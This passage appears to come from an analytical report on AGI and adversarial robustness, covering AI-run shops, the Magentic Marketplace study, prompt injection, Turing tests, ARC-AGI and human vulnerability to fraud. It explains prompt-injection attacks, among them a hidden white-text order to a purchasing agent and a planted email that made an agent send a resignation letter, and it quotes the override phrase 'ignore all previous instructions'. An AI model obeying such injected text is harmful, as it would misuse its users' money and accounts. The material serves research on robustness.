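Andon Labs' other businesses have had similar trouble without any known attacker. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the company's café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that the AI often costs at least as much as the café takes in. In a test that began on 30 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 had lost money after 77 hours. Astra ranked first with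 an average loss of $89 and no sales. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a business selling same-day funeral programs that made two sales and lost $503. The test is harsh, since few new businesses run by people would make a profit in three days either.

AI-run vending machines come closer to the pattern seen in Go, where a program excels in ordinary play but is easy to beat with the right trick. In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulation of a year in the vending business, Claude Opus 4 passed the human baseline in May 2025, and later models have kept setting records. technews also reports that by the end of 2025 the best models could run real machines at a profit. At that time, the Journal's reporters were emptying their own AI-run machine.

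### Manipulation in a simulated market

Real shops have too few customers, and too many things going wrong at once, for anyone to compare models carefully. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by simulating both sides of a market. Some AI agents acted for customers who wanted, for example, a restaurant meal with particular dishes and features, and others acted for the businesses. Each customer's agent searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared their offers and paid one.

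The researchers then made some businesses dishonest. Some claimed false awards or invented large numbers of satisfied customers. Others warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. The most direct attacks used prompt injection, placing instructions in the business's text that were meant to override the customer's. The researchers measured how much money each tactic diverted to the dishonest business.

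None of the tactics affected Claude Sonnet 4's choices. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but was vulnerable to the strongest prompt injection. Prompt injection made GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, send all payments to the dishonest business. The two smaller models also paid more to businesses that falsely claimed credentials or popularity.

Sonnet 4's result is encouraging, but the businesses used tactics that the researchers had written in advance, and nobody kept revising them until one worked. Claudius ran on Sonnet 4.0 for part of Project Vend's second phase, and people who could talk to it for months found plenty of ways to mislead it. The two settings differ in many ways, but the contrast resembles the one between fixed and adaptive jailbreaks.

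In the simulation, the models also tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. A seller who discovered this could win business without lying, by answering first.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and whatever it reads as one stream of text. Suppose a company asks an agent to find the cheapest supplier of printer paper, and one supplier's website contains white text on a white background stating that the buyer has already approved this supplier and that the agent should place the order now. A person would never see the text, or if they did, would wonder why a supplier was giving orders. The model has to infer from context which words come from its employer, and it can get this wrong.

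Ordinary software has a better solution to a similar problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form that expects a name or address. Programmers can prevent this by sending their own command and the customer's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. Developers can mark some text as untrusted and train a model to ignore instructions in it, but the model still processes the marks and the text together.

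The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection. It advises them to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit the damage. For instance, an agent that reads messages from strangers should not also have unrestricted access to sensitive tools.

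OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in December 2025, in a post about Atlas's browser agent. It compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and said a complete solution was unlikely. The company had trained an automated attacker to search for weaknesses. In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's boss a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks found this way.

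Neither organization claims that progress is impossible, and large attack competitions on agents provide some evidence of how much newer models have improved. But agents become more exposed to attack as they become more useful. A purchasing agent has to read outside text to compare suppliers and spend money to buy from them. Anthropic withheld a payment interface from Claudius, so a person had to approve every purchase. This limited how much a trick could cost, but it also meant that a human still did part of the shopkeeper's job.

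### How much work involves people trying to cheat

OpenAI's charter sets the standard of "most economically valuable work", so how much robustness it implies depends on how much of that work involves opponents. Purchasing agents deal with suppliers who inflate prices, insurance staff with false claims, and sales staff with customers who invent competing offers.

*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) uses the term "adversarial co-evolution" for tasks in which intelligent opponents keep adapting to exploit the AI's behavior, so that each solution changes the problem. Li's simplest example is spam on a small hobby forum, where nothing important is at stake but spammers will find a way around each new filter within weeks.

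Li argues that such features belong to the tasks themselves and will remain as AI improves. That is too strong as a general claim about adversaries. Opponents of the poker program Cepheus can adapt as much as they like, but none can win more than a trivial amount. Trade is much more open-ended than poker, so nobody can compute a similar strategy for a shop. But people face the same arms race, and that doesn't show they will always handle it better than machines.

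Li's paper rates 19 tasks from finance, medicine, law, education and other fields. It rates adversarial co-evolution as high in six, including trial strategy, content moderation and checks against money laundering, and moderate in three more. That is nearly half the list, but Li chose the tasks to illustrate a theory, not to represent the economy. Some ratings are also debatable. For example, the paper gives credit underwriting no adversarial rating, although some applicants lie about their income and learn which lies work.

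The share of work that involves human adversaries depends mostly on how strict the definition is. Legal and protective-service jobs, many of which exist because of opponents, make up about 3% of American employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Adding fraud investigators, claims handlers and some traders might bring the total to 5%. Sales jobs are roughly another 9%. A definition that includes every job in which someone could profit by deceiving the worker probably covers more than half of all work, including managers, teachers who grade homework and anyone who opens email from strangers. These are rough estimates, and shares of employment differ from shares of economic value.

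The estimate matters because a system can fail at some tasks and still outperform people at "most" work. Suppose "most" means more than half of all work by value, and a system fails at every task that involves adversaries. If those tasks make up 10% of the total, the system can still qualify by outperforming people at about 56% of the remaining work. If they make up 40%, it must outperform people at about 83% of the rest. If they make up 50% or more, it cannot qualify.

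A few encounters with adversaries can decide whether someone can do a job, so counting the hours spent with them would understate the problem. A cashier may meet one swindler in a thousand customers, but a shop can't employ a cashier who will give that swindler everything in the register. Employers can sometimes leave honest transactions to an agent and send suspicious ones to a person, but the agent then has to recognize the suspicious ones.

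## Turing tests and puzzle benchmarks built by people looking for failures

Some tests of AI depend on people trying to find a machine's weaknesses. In the Turing test, an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person by questioning both. The designers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, look for tasks that ordinary people find easy and current AI systems can't do. AI systems have now passed a short version of the Turing test and scored full marks on the latest version of ARC-AGI. Neither result shows how these systems would do against someone who had practiced on them for weeks, as the attackers of the Go program KataGo did.

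### The interrogator as an adversary

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably tell them apart. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions.

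The interrogator in a Turing test is an adaptive adversary because each question can depend on the last answer. If a witness is vague about a childhood pet, the interrogator can ask what the pet was called, how it died and who buried it. A written exam doesn't allow this because its questions are fixed in advance. But interrogators have poor access to the witness, since they see only text, can't return to an earlier point in the conversation and have little time. Turing's prediction also concerned an average interrogator, not the one best able to expose the machine.

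One advantage of the game over most tests of jailbreaks and AI shopkeepers is its human baseline, since a human witness faces the same interrogator at the same time. The machine only has to do as well as the witness, not withstand every question.

### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, some as interrogator and some as human witness. A round lasted up to five minutes, and the interrogator talked to both witnesses on a split screen. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages.

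Jones and Bergen gave some models only a minimal instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses some slang, usually writes fewer than five words and never ends a sentence with a period. The character had limited knowledge of the world and didn't pretend otherwise. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

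| Machine witness | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% |

Jones and Bergen conclude that both models with the persona passed. The low score for ELIZA shows that the interrogators weren't just guessing.

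GPT-4.5's 73% suggests that interrogators detected a difference between it and a person, since otherwise they would have chosen it about half the time. They mistook that difference for a sign that it was the human. An interrogator who had played many games against this persona, and found out each time which witness was the AI, could have chosen whichever witness seemed less human and been right about 73% of the time. Nobody in the study could do this, because each interrogator met GPT-4.5 with the persona only once. The study therefore tested adaptation within one short conversation, but it didn't test whether an attacker could return to the same frozen system and use what they learned from earlier games, as the attackers who beat KataGo did.

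Most interrogators also used weak tactics. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre to see how the witnesses would react, or tried a standard jailbreak such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, but few did either. Jones and Bergen suggest teaching these tactics to all interrogators, though it isn't certain that this would help, because the interrogators who used them may have been more skillful to begin with.

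They also found no consistent relationship between accuracy and how much people knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. This is some evidence that general familiarity with AI isn't enough to detect it, but people who chat with an AI every day haven't necessarily practiced detecting one. The researchers propose recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, running longer tests and paying interrogators for correct answers.

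### Two hours with a skeptical judge

A bet made in 2002 uses a much harder test. The futurist Ray Kurzweil wagered that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet that none would. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules they agreed on.

In each trial, three judges question one computer and three people, known as foils, over text chat. Every judge spends two hours with every candidate, so the computer has to withstand six hours of questioning in total. The foils must be strangers to the judges, and all four candidates may invent a life story. The computer has to meet two conditions:

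- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

The second condition prevents a computer from passing just because the judges are generous. If they called all four candidates human but consistently ranked the computer last, it would fail. Even a perfect imitation could fail a single trial through bad luck, since the judges would be ranking four equally convincing candidates at random. The rules require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer must pass.

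The rules don't require expert judges either. A committee chooses them, with one member for Kurzweil, one for Kapor and a third who holds a middle position, so Kapor's side can press for judges who know what to look for. The committee may also decide whether the judges can practice on the computer beforehand, which the general rules leave open. Practice could matter more than the length of the interviews. Kellin Pelrine, the amateur who beat KataGo, had studied the attack before he played. A judge who already had a list of questions that a particular model gets wrong might need only a few minutes to identify it.

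In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil doubted that a conversation of about fifteen minutes would be enough. GPT-4.5's result therefore doesn't come close to settling the bet, though forecasters expect him to win. In autumn 2025, they put the chance at 85% on Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. More recent models are far more capable than GPT-4.5, but their capability at other tasks doesn't show whether they would pass the test. The AGI Society's review of GPT-6 Astra lists evidence for Turing's game only from earlier GPT models.

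### Imitating people is a separate skill

The most common objection to the Turing test is that it rewards resemblance to people, which requires traits besides intelligence and sometimes means seeming less intelligent. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because quick, perfect answers would give it away. In Jones and Bergen's study, not knowing something was one of the best signs that a witness was human, and the persona helped GPT-4.5 by making it appear less knowledgeable.

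The scores in the study support the objection, because a ranking of these systems by intelligence would look very different. Instructions to adopt the persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, from 36% to 73%, without changing the model. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o, which is vastly more capable. Some interrogators took ELIZA for the human because they found it sarcastic or rude and didn't expect that of an AI.

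Jones and Bergen reply that a machine can't pass the test with simple tricks alone, since it has to seem more human than a real person in a direct comparison. They also say it doesn't matter that people wrote the persona, because a developer could train a model to behave that way without instructions in the prompt. Both points are fair, but they support treating the result as a measure of successful imitation. Jones and Bergen describe the game as a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence.

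Turing anticipated this problem. He wrote that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, but that this need not trouble anyone if a machine does pass. On this reading, failing the test doesn't show that a machine lacks intelligence, since it might fail only because it truthfully said it was a machine. Passing after many hours with practiced judges would be strong evidence of both intelligence and robustness, because the judges would have found no weakness that a person doesn't share.

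A definition of AGI therefore shouldn't require a system to pass as human. It could keep the Turing test's interrogator but let the machine admit what it is, and have the interrogator search for anything that people do easily and the machine can't. ARC-AGI's designers carry out this kind of search, though much more slowly.

### Chollet's criterion

Chollet, ARC-AGI's creator, proposed in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer make tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. This practical test complements his definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. It depends on whether people searching for failures can still find them, whereas most criteria for AGI name a set of tasks.

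A benchmark score is an AI system's average performance on the benchmark's tasks. By Chollet's criterion, AGI has arrived when nobody can devise a task on which ordinary people do much better than the AI system. This is a worst-case standard, since one such task is enough to fail it, but it is lenient because it ignores tasks that people also fail.

Taken literally, Chollet's criterion already includes robustness. Defending a ring of stones against the cyclic attack is easy for an amateur Go player and hard for KataGo, so it is the kind of task he has in mind. The criterion also resembles the "human robustness" that Tseng and colleagues defined for Go, extended from one game to everything people do. But a computer found the cyclic attack, while ARC-AGI's designers are people who look for tasks that all the leading systems of the day do poorly on. Their puzzles therefore reveal shared gaps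 in ability more than the quirks of one network.

Benchmark designers also adapt only between versions. During a test, nobody chooses the next puzzle based on the system's last answer. After a version has been out for a while, the designers study which puzzles systems solve and how, then build another version. For example, staff at ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, reviewed 160 recordings of play and the models' written reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

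### Three versions in seven years

The first version of ARC dates from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The designers hide some puzzles so that developers can't train on them. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every one. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020. Progress was slow until December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on another hidden set, using a large amount of computation.

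Version 2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but puzzles chosen to be harder for the new reasoning models. The score for o3 fell to about 3%. The designers had also tested each puzzle on between two and ten members of the public without special training, and at least two solved it. This shows that each puzzle can be solved by some ordinary people, but not that most people would find it easy, since a puzzle that two out of ten solved would qualify.

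In December 2025, ARC Prize reported 37.6% for the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, and 24% for the winner of its public contest. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25% a year later. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes 95.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Version 3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that at each step a system receives a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colors and a list of permitted actions. It has to work out what the objects are, what its actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions it uses on each level with the number used by people new to the game. A system gets 100% if it completes every level at least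 as efficiently as the human baseline.

| Version | Launch | Early AI score | Score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | At or close to 100% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | About 3% (o3) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | March 2026 | 0.51% | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | | | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

AI has taken less time to master each version than the one before. The first lasted about five years and the second less than two. On the third, the best verified score on the hidden games was 7.78% in July 2026, but GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with the adapted set-up at the start of September, less than six months after the third version launched.

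### Why one model has two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on version 3 in November 2026 with the adapted set-up and 70.3% with the standard one. Under the standard set-up, a model can keep only the notes it writes from one step to the next. Under the adapted set-up, it also keeps its private reasoning, and the software condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. Other models also score higher with the adapted set-up. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with it and 49.8% with the standard one.

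The difference had caused an argument in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly at simple games. The paper reported that the official software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that it used one standard approach, without company-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. By September, ARC Prize was reporting both scores.

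The adapted score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a human player doesn't forget their train of thought after each move. The standard score is better for comparing models, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions too. The 30-point difference doesn't measure adversarial robustness, because nobody chose the standard set-up to make Astra fail, and a different piece of software removes the problem.

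Software around the model can make up for even more. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. With this method, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games. The best verified score on the hidden games that month was below 8%. But developers can study the public games for as long as they like, and the method allowed a second try at any game that went badly.

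### What full marks show

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set its human baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra beat this baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions on average. GPT-6.2 Astra used 64.1% fewer on the 25 public games, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), a Chinese report on the model's release. Action counts measure how much experience a system needs but leave out what it costs to run. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 in computation, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

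The designers had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after learning to finish the games. Instead, a model that has learned how a game works generally plays it about as efficiently as a person. People looking for lasting weaknesses in AI can be wrong about where they are.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and calls Astra's result a major milestone. But it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and it had warned at the launch of version 3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system was one. Unlike much of ordinary life, the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026) praised its ability to build models of unfamiliar games, but wrote that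 nobody knew how robust that ability was and called this "THE key question".

The games also have no opponent who wants the player to lose. A few contain guards and patrols, but these follow rules the designers fixed in advance. If a person redesigned each level after watching Astra play the previous one, the games would test robustness to an adaptive adversary, which the present scores don't measure.

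### Can the designers still find easy tasks?

A perfect score on one version of ARC-AGI doesn't meet Chollet's criterion if the designers can make another that people find easy and AI finds hard. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones. A low score would reveal a limit of AI. But most people find inventing things hard too, so unless the designers find inventions that ordinary people make easily, the test would move away from Chollet's criterion and might instead measure how far AI is from exceptional humans.

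It seems premature to conclude from this that easy tasks are running out, because the designers need tasks that a computer can easily present and score, and many things people find easy don't fit this format. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, which got full marks on version 3, solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what its user wanted. Most office workers work this out without thinking. A new shop assistant would quickly learn not to give away the stock, but this is hard to test with a colored-grid puzzle.

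Chollet's criterion can also never be fully confirmed. One new task that people do easily and AI can't would show that AGI hasn't arrived, but failing to find one may only mean that nobody looked in the right place. Local best response has the same limitation in poker. Skilled people missed KataGo's trouble with rings for years, so a serious attempt to meet the criterion would have to let the designers use computers to search for such tasks.

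### Two kinds of adversary

The tests differ most in when the adversary can adapt and what they know about the system.

| | Five-minute Turing test | Kurzweil and Kapor's test | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | An untrained interrogator | Three judges chosen by a committee | Professional puzzle designers |
| What they see | The witness's messages | The candidate's messages | Scores, recordings of play and some written reasoning |
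| When they can adapt | During one conversation | During two hours with each candidate | Between versions, over months or years |
| Attempts at one system | One | One per judge in each trial | Many puzzles, fixed in advance |
| Human comparison | A person answers the same interrogator | Three people answer the same judges | People attempt the same puzzles |
| What a pass shows | Most untrained people can't pick out the machine in five minutes | Determined judges can't reliably pick it out in two hours | The system learns new puzzles of this kind as well as people do |

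ARC-AGI's designers have far more time and information than a Turing test interrogator. But once a version is public, companies can improve their models until they pass, and the designers can't respond until the next release. An interrogator can respond during the test, and the machine has to answer whatever question comes next. When Nasr and colleagues tested defenses for language models, they also let attackers adapt to each defense.

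A stricter test could combine the two. The developer would freeze a system and give skilled attackers several weeks to produce tasks that it fails. The attackers could use computers to help them search. Ordinary people who had never seen the tasks would then attempt them under the same conditions, including any lies or pressure used on the machine. Only tasks that these people handled well would count against the system. This would test robustness without requiring the machine to pose as human or be perfect, but the result would depend heavily on how well people resist attackers who have had weeks to prepare.

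## People as targets of adaptive manipulation

People have general intelligence, yet other people cheat them every day. A robustness requirement therefore needs a human baseline, meaning how often people fail under the same attack. Fraud statistics, phishing tests and laboratory experiments each provide part of that baseline. However, attackers can restart an AI model but not a person, which complicates every comparison.

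### What fraud figures show

Americans filed about 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with reported losses of $15.9 billion, according to *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Reported losses had risen nearly 430% since 2020, largely because more people were losing $100,000 or more. Most victims never report a fraud. In one study cited in the testimony, only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Allowing for unreported cases, the FTC estimates that fraud may have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024.

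The methods are often simple. Imposter scams, in which criminals pretend to represent a bank, company or government, led to over a million reports and $3.5 billion in losses in 2025. Some of the costliest begin with a fake security alert. The criminal then persuades the victim to move money to "protect" it. The FTC notes that the victim's available funds are often the only limit on the loss. Claudius, Anthropic's AI shopkeeper, similarly gave reporters its entire stock.

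Trained employees make such mistakes too. FBI figures put losses from business email compromise at $3 billion in 2025. In this type of fraud, criminals pose as an executive or supplier and persuade staff to send a payment, much as the reporters used a forged board document on Claudius and its AI boss. (The FBI and FTC totals can't be added together, because their data overlap, as AARP, an organization for older Americans, points out.)

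These figures show that crude attacks work on many people, but they don't give a success rate because nobody counts failed attempts. A text message that fools ten people may have reached a thousand phones or a million.

### Phishing and persuasion

Researchers running a phishing study send the messages themselves, so they know how many people received them. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on 101 participants divided into four groups. In the group sent generic phishing emails, 12% clicked a link. The rate was 54% for personalized emails from human experts, and the same for emails from an AI system that researched each target online and wrote the message without human help. It was 56% when a person could correct the AI's work.

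More than half of these people clicked on the first attempt by an attacker who had received no feedback from them, though many people who click would stop before typing in a password. The groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between generic and personalized messages is too large to be due to chance.

In persuasion experiments, the attacker can adapt during a conversation. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took an online quiz for money while chatting with a persuader who pushed them toward a particular answer, sometimes the wrong one. The persuader was either another person, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for the human persuaders. Claude was more persuasive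 whether it argued for right or wrong answers.

Some of this compliance was reasonable, since a person who doesn't know an answer should give some weight to a confident explanation. But quiz takers lost money when they believed a false explanation, and a chatbot that was far from the best available by late 2026 already misled them more often than people paid to mislead them did.

### An adversary trained on a model of people

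Phishers usually get one or two attempts at each target. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, gave their attacker far more practice by building a substitute for the victim. They considered training it directly on people unfeasible, because it needed a great many games and people respond slowly. Instead, they worked in three stages:

1. They collected data on people playing a simple game with no adversary, and trained a small neural network to predict each player's next choice.
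2. They froze this network and trained an adversary, by trial and error, to steer its choices.
3. They let the adversary control the game while new volunteers played.

In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It tried to make players prefer a target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. The 157 volunteers chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards.

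The adversary did this by controlling which rewards people saw. It placed rewards on the target square when a player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose that one. Some simulated players tended to return to the target square after an unrewarded try at the other one. The adversary learned to place the other square's reward on that next turn, when they would probably miss it.

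The adversary tracked each volunteer by feeding their choices into the frozen network and reading its internal state. It had done somewhat better against the network alone, which chose the target 76.4% of the time. The training also had to suit the opponent, since an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the model of human players to choose the target only 58.1% of the time.

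In another game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and do nothing when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only reorder the shapes, and it received no information about how anyone responded. Average errors over 350 turns rose from 9.5 to 11.7, an increase of 23%.

In each of the third game's ten rounds, the volunteer received 20 units of money and could send some to the adversary. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the adversary chose how much to return. As in a confidence trick, an adversary trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing more, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than an adversary that repaid at random. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary to divide the money fairly, and it narrowed the gap between the players' earnings.

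These results show that people are predictable enough for a program to steer them, but the results are weaker evidence that people have poor judgment. Choosing a square that has been giving rewards is sensible for someone with no reason to suspect a trick. The volunteers also had no one to consult, and the experiments didn't test whether they would resist the same strategy better after learning how it worked.

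### Images that shift human judgment

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, such as a picture of a panda altered slightly so that a neural network labels it a gibbon. Attackers usually find the right alterations by using the network's parameters to calculate how each pixel affects its answer. They can't do this with a brain, so researchers have made images that fool several networks and then tested them on people.

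In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered images to fool ten networks, each with an added layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. They showed the altered images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a distracting pattern, and asked them to choose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, they turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture, which kept the amount of visual noise the same but almost never fooled a network.

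People made more mistakes with the adversarial images than with the controls. When a picture showed neither a cat nor a dog and people had to choose between the two, they leaned toward the one the changes to the image were designed to suggest. With no time limit, the changes generally did not alter what people saw.

Later experiments removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Neither version had to look anything like a cat, and participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, according to Google DeepMind (2024). Yet in three experiments with almost 400 people each, they picked the version the networks favored about 3 to 7 percentage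 points more often than chance, on average.

An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks fell to near chance once researchers controlled for the choice of images and the answer options. In the 2023 experiments, both options came from the same picture, which rules out some superficial clues that people could have used before. The effect remained but was small, and people still made relatively few errors when asked to name a single altered image.

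The table compares the measured effects. For brief images, it shows the 95% confidence interval that Veerabadran and colleagues report for an experiment with the same design and number of participants as the 2018 experiment.

| Experiment | People tested with the adversary | Effect on people | Effect on a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | 157 | Target chosen 70% of the time, against a baseline of 50% | 76.4% |
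| Pressing a key | 139 | 11.7 errors, against 9.5 with a random order | |
| Naming images shown briefly | 38 | Error rate 4 to 9 percentage points above the control | 57% to 89% of attacks succeeded |
| Comparing images, smallest changes | 389 | 52% chose the favored image, against 50% by chance | 85.3% |

The image results suggest that human vision is much more robust than the networks, but researchers optimized each image against networks and only then tried it on people. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that people with unlimited time might still be very vulnerable to images designed for the human brain. The measured effects are therefore a lower limit on human vulnerability, much as local best response gives a lower limit on a poker program's exploitability. In the game with two squares, researchers had a model of the people they were trying to manipulate and produced a much larger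 effect, but the tasks are too different to say how much of this was due to the model.

### Trying again after a failure

If each try at an attack has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.999^n. This passes 50% after 693 tries and reaches about 99.3% after 5,000. So even if an agent resists 99.9% of attempts, an attacker using a program to send messages could expect to beat it in an afternoon.

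This calculation suits a frozen model because the attacker can start each attempt in a new conversation, with no record of the 4,999 failures before it. Whether the tries are independent depends on where the one-in-1,000 chance comes from. If a message works occasionally because the model's replies vary at random, the attacker can keep sending it, but each further success will take about another 1,000 tries. If one message in 1,000 works every time, the attacker has to try different messages, but the one that finally works will keep working until the developer blocks it.

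A person who remembers earlier attempts is much harder to wear down. Suppose the first attempt has the same 0.1% chance of success, but each failure makes the person a little more suspicious and cuts the next attempt's chance by a tenth. The attacker's overall chance of success is then at most 0.001 + 0.0009 + 0.00081 and so on, which stays below 1% however long the attacker continues, compared with 99.3% when the person doesn't become more suspicious.

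Fraudsters get around this by approaching 5,000 people once each. If each person has an independent 0.1% chance of falling for the trick, the attacker again has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one victim. This works when any victim will do, as in most mass-market fraud, but it doesn't help a thief who needs to get past one particular receptionist.

### A simulated Magnus Carlsen

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagined giving attackers the same access to a person, through a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen that anyone could query millions of times. An attacker could train a program against the simulation, learn the program's winning method and then play the real Carlsen. The commenter thought it borderline whether this would count as beating him, because with enough help from a computer "it's no longer you playing".

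The post leaned more toward counting the win, with an exception. It argued that if the program found two odd opening moves that would give Carlsen a stroke and make him play at random, nobody could call that beating him. The objection was to how simple such a flaw would be, and would stand even if the flaw had been easy to find.

This is a reasonable way to award credit for a chess game, but not a good way to measure robustness. A flaw that anyone can trigger with two moves is the worst kind, whether or not the person who triggers it deserves credit. For a definition of general intelligence, the attacker's credit matters less than what the failure reveals about the victim. If Carlsen repeatedly misjudged a type of position, that would reveal a gap in his understanding of chess, whereas a stroke would reveal a medical problem.

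The author also doubted that Carlsen has any flaw that a generally weak player could exploit, the way amateurs have exploited KataGo's trouble with rings of stones. The author thought a program trained on the simulation would find weaknesses and win consistently, but that only another elite grandmaster could exploit any pattern in them. If so, Carlsen's weaknesses differ in kind from KataGo's, and a standard based only on whether ordinary people would avoid the mistake would distinguish them.

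Nobody can test this without the simulation. Carlsen's opponents have studied his games with computers for years, so they would probably have found an easy trick if it showed up in his ordinary play. But the same reasoning would have failed for KataGo, because skilled players missed its weakness until researchers trained a program to look for it. Outside chess, weak attackers often beat capable people. A criminal with a script about a fake security alert doesn't need to know more about money than the victim. The adversary that steered volunteers between two squares was a small program with no other abilities. The author's expectation is therefore more plausible for a champion at his own game than for people in general.

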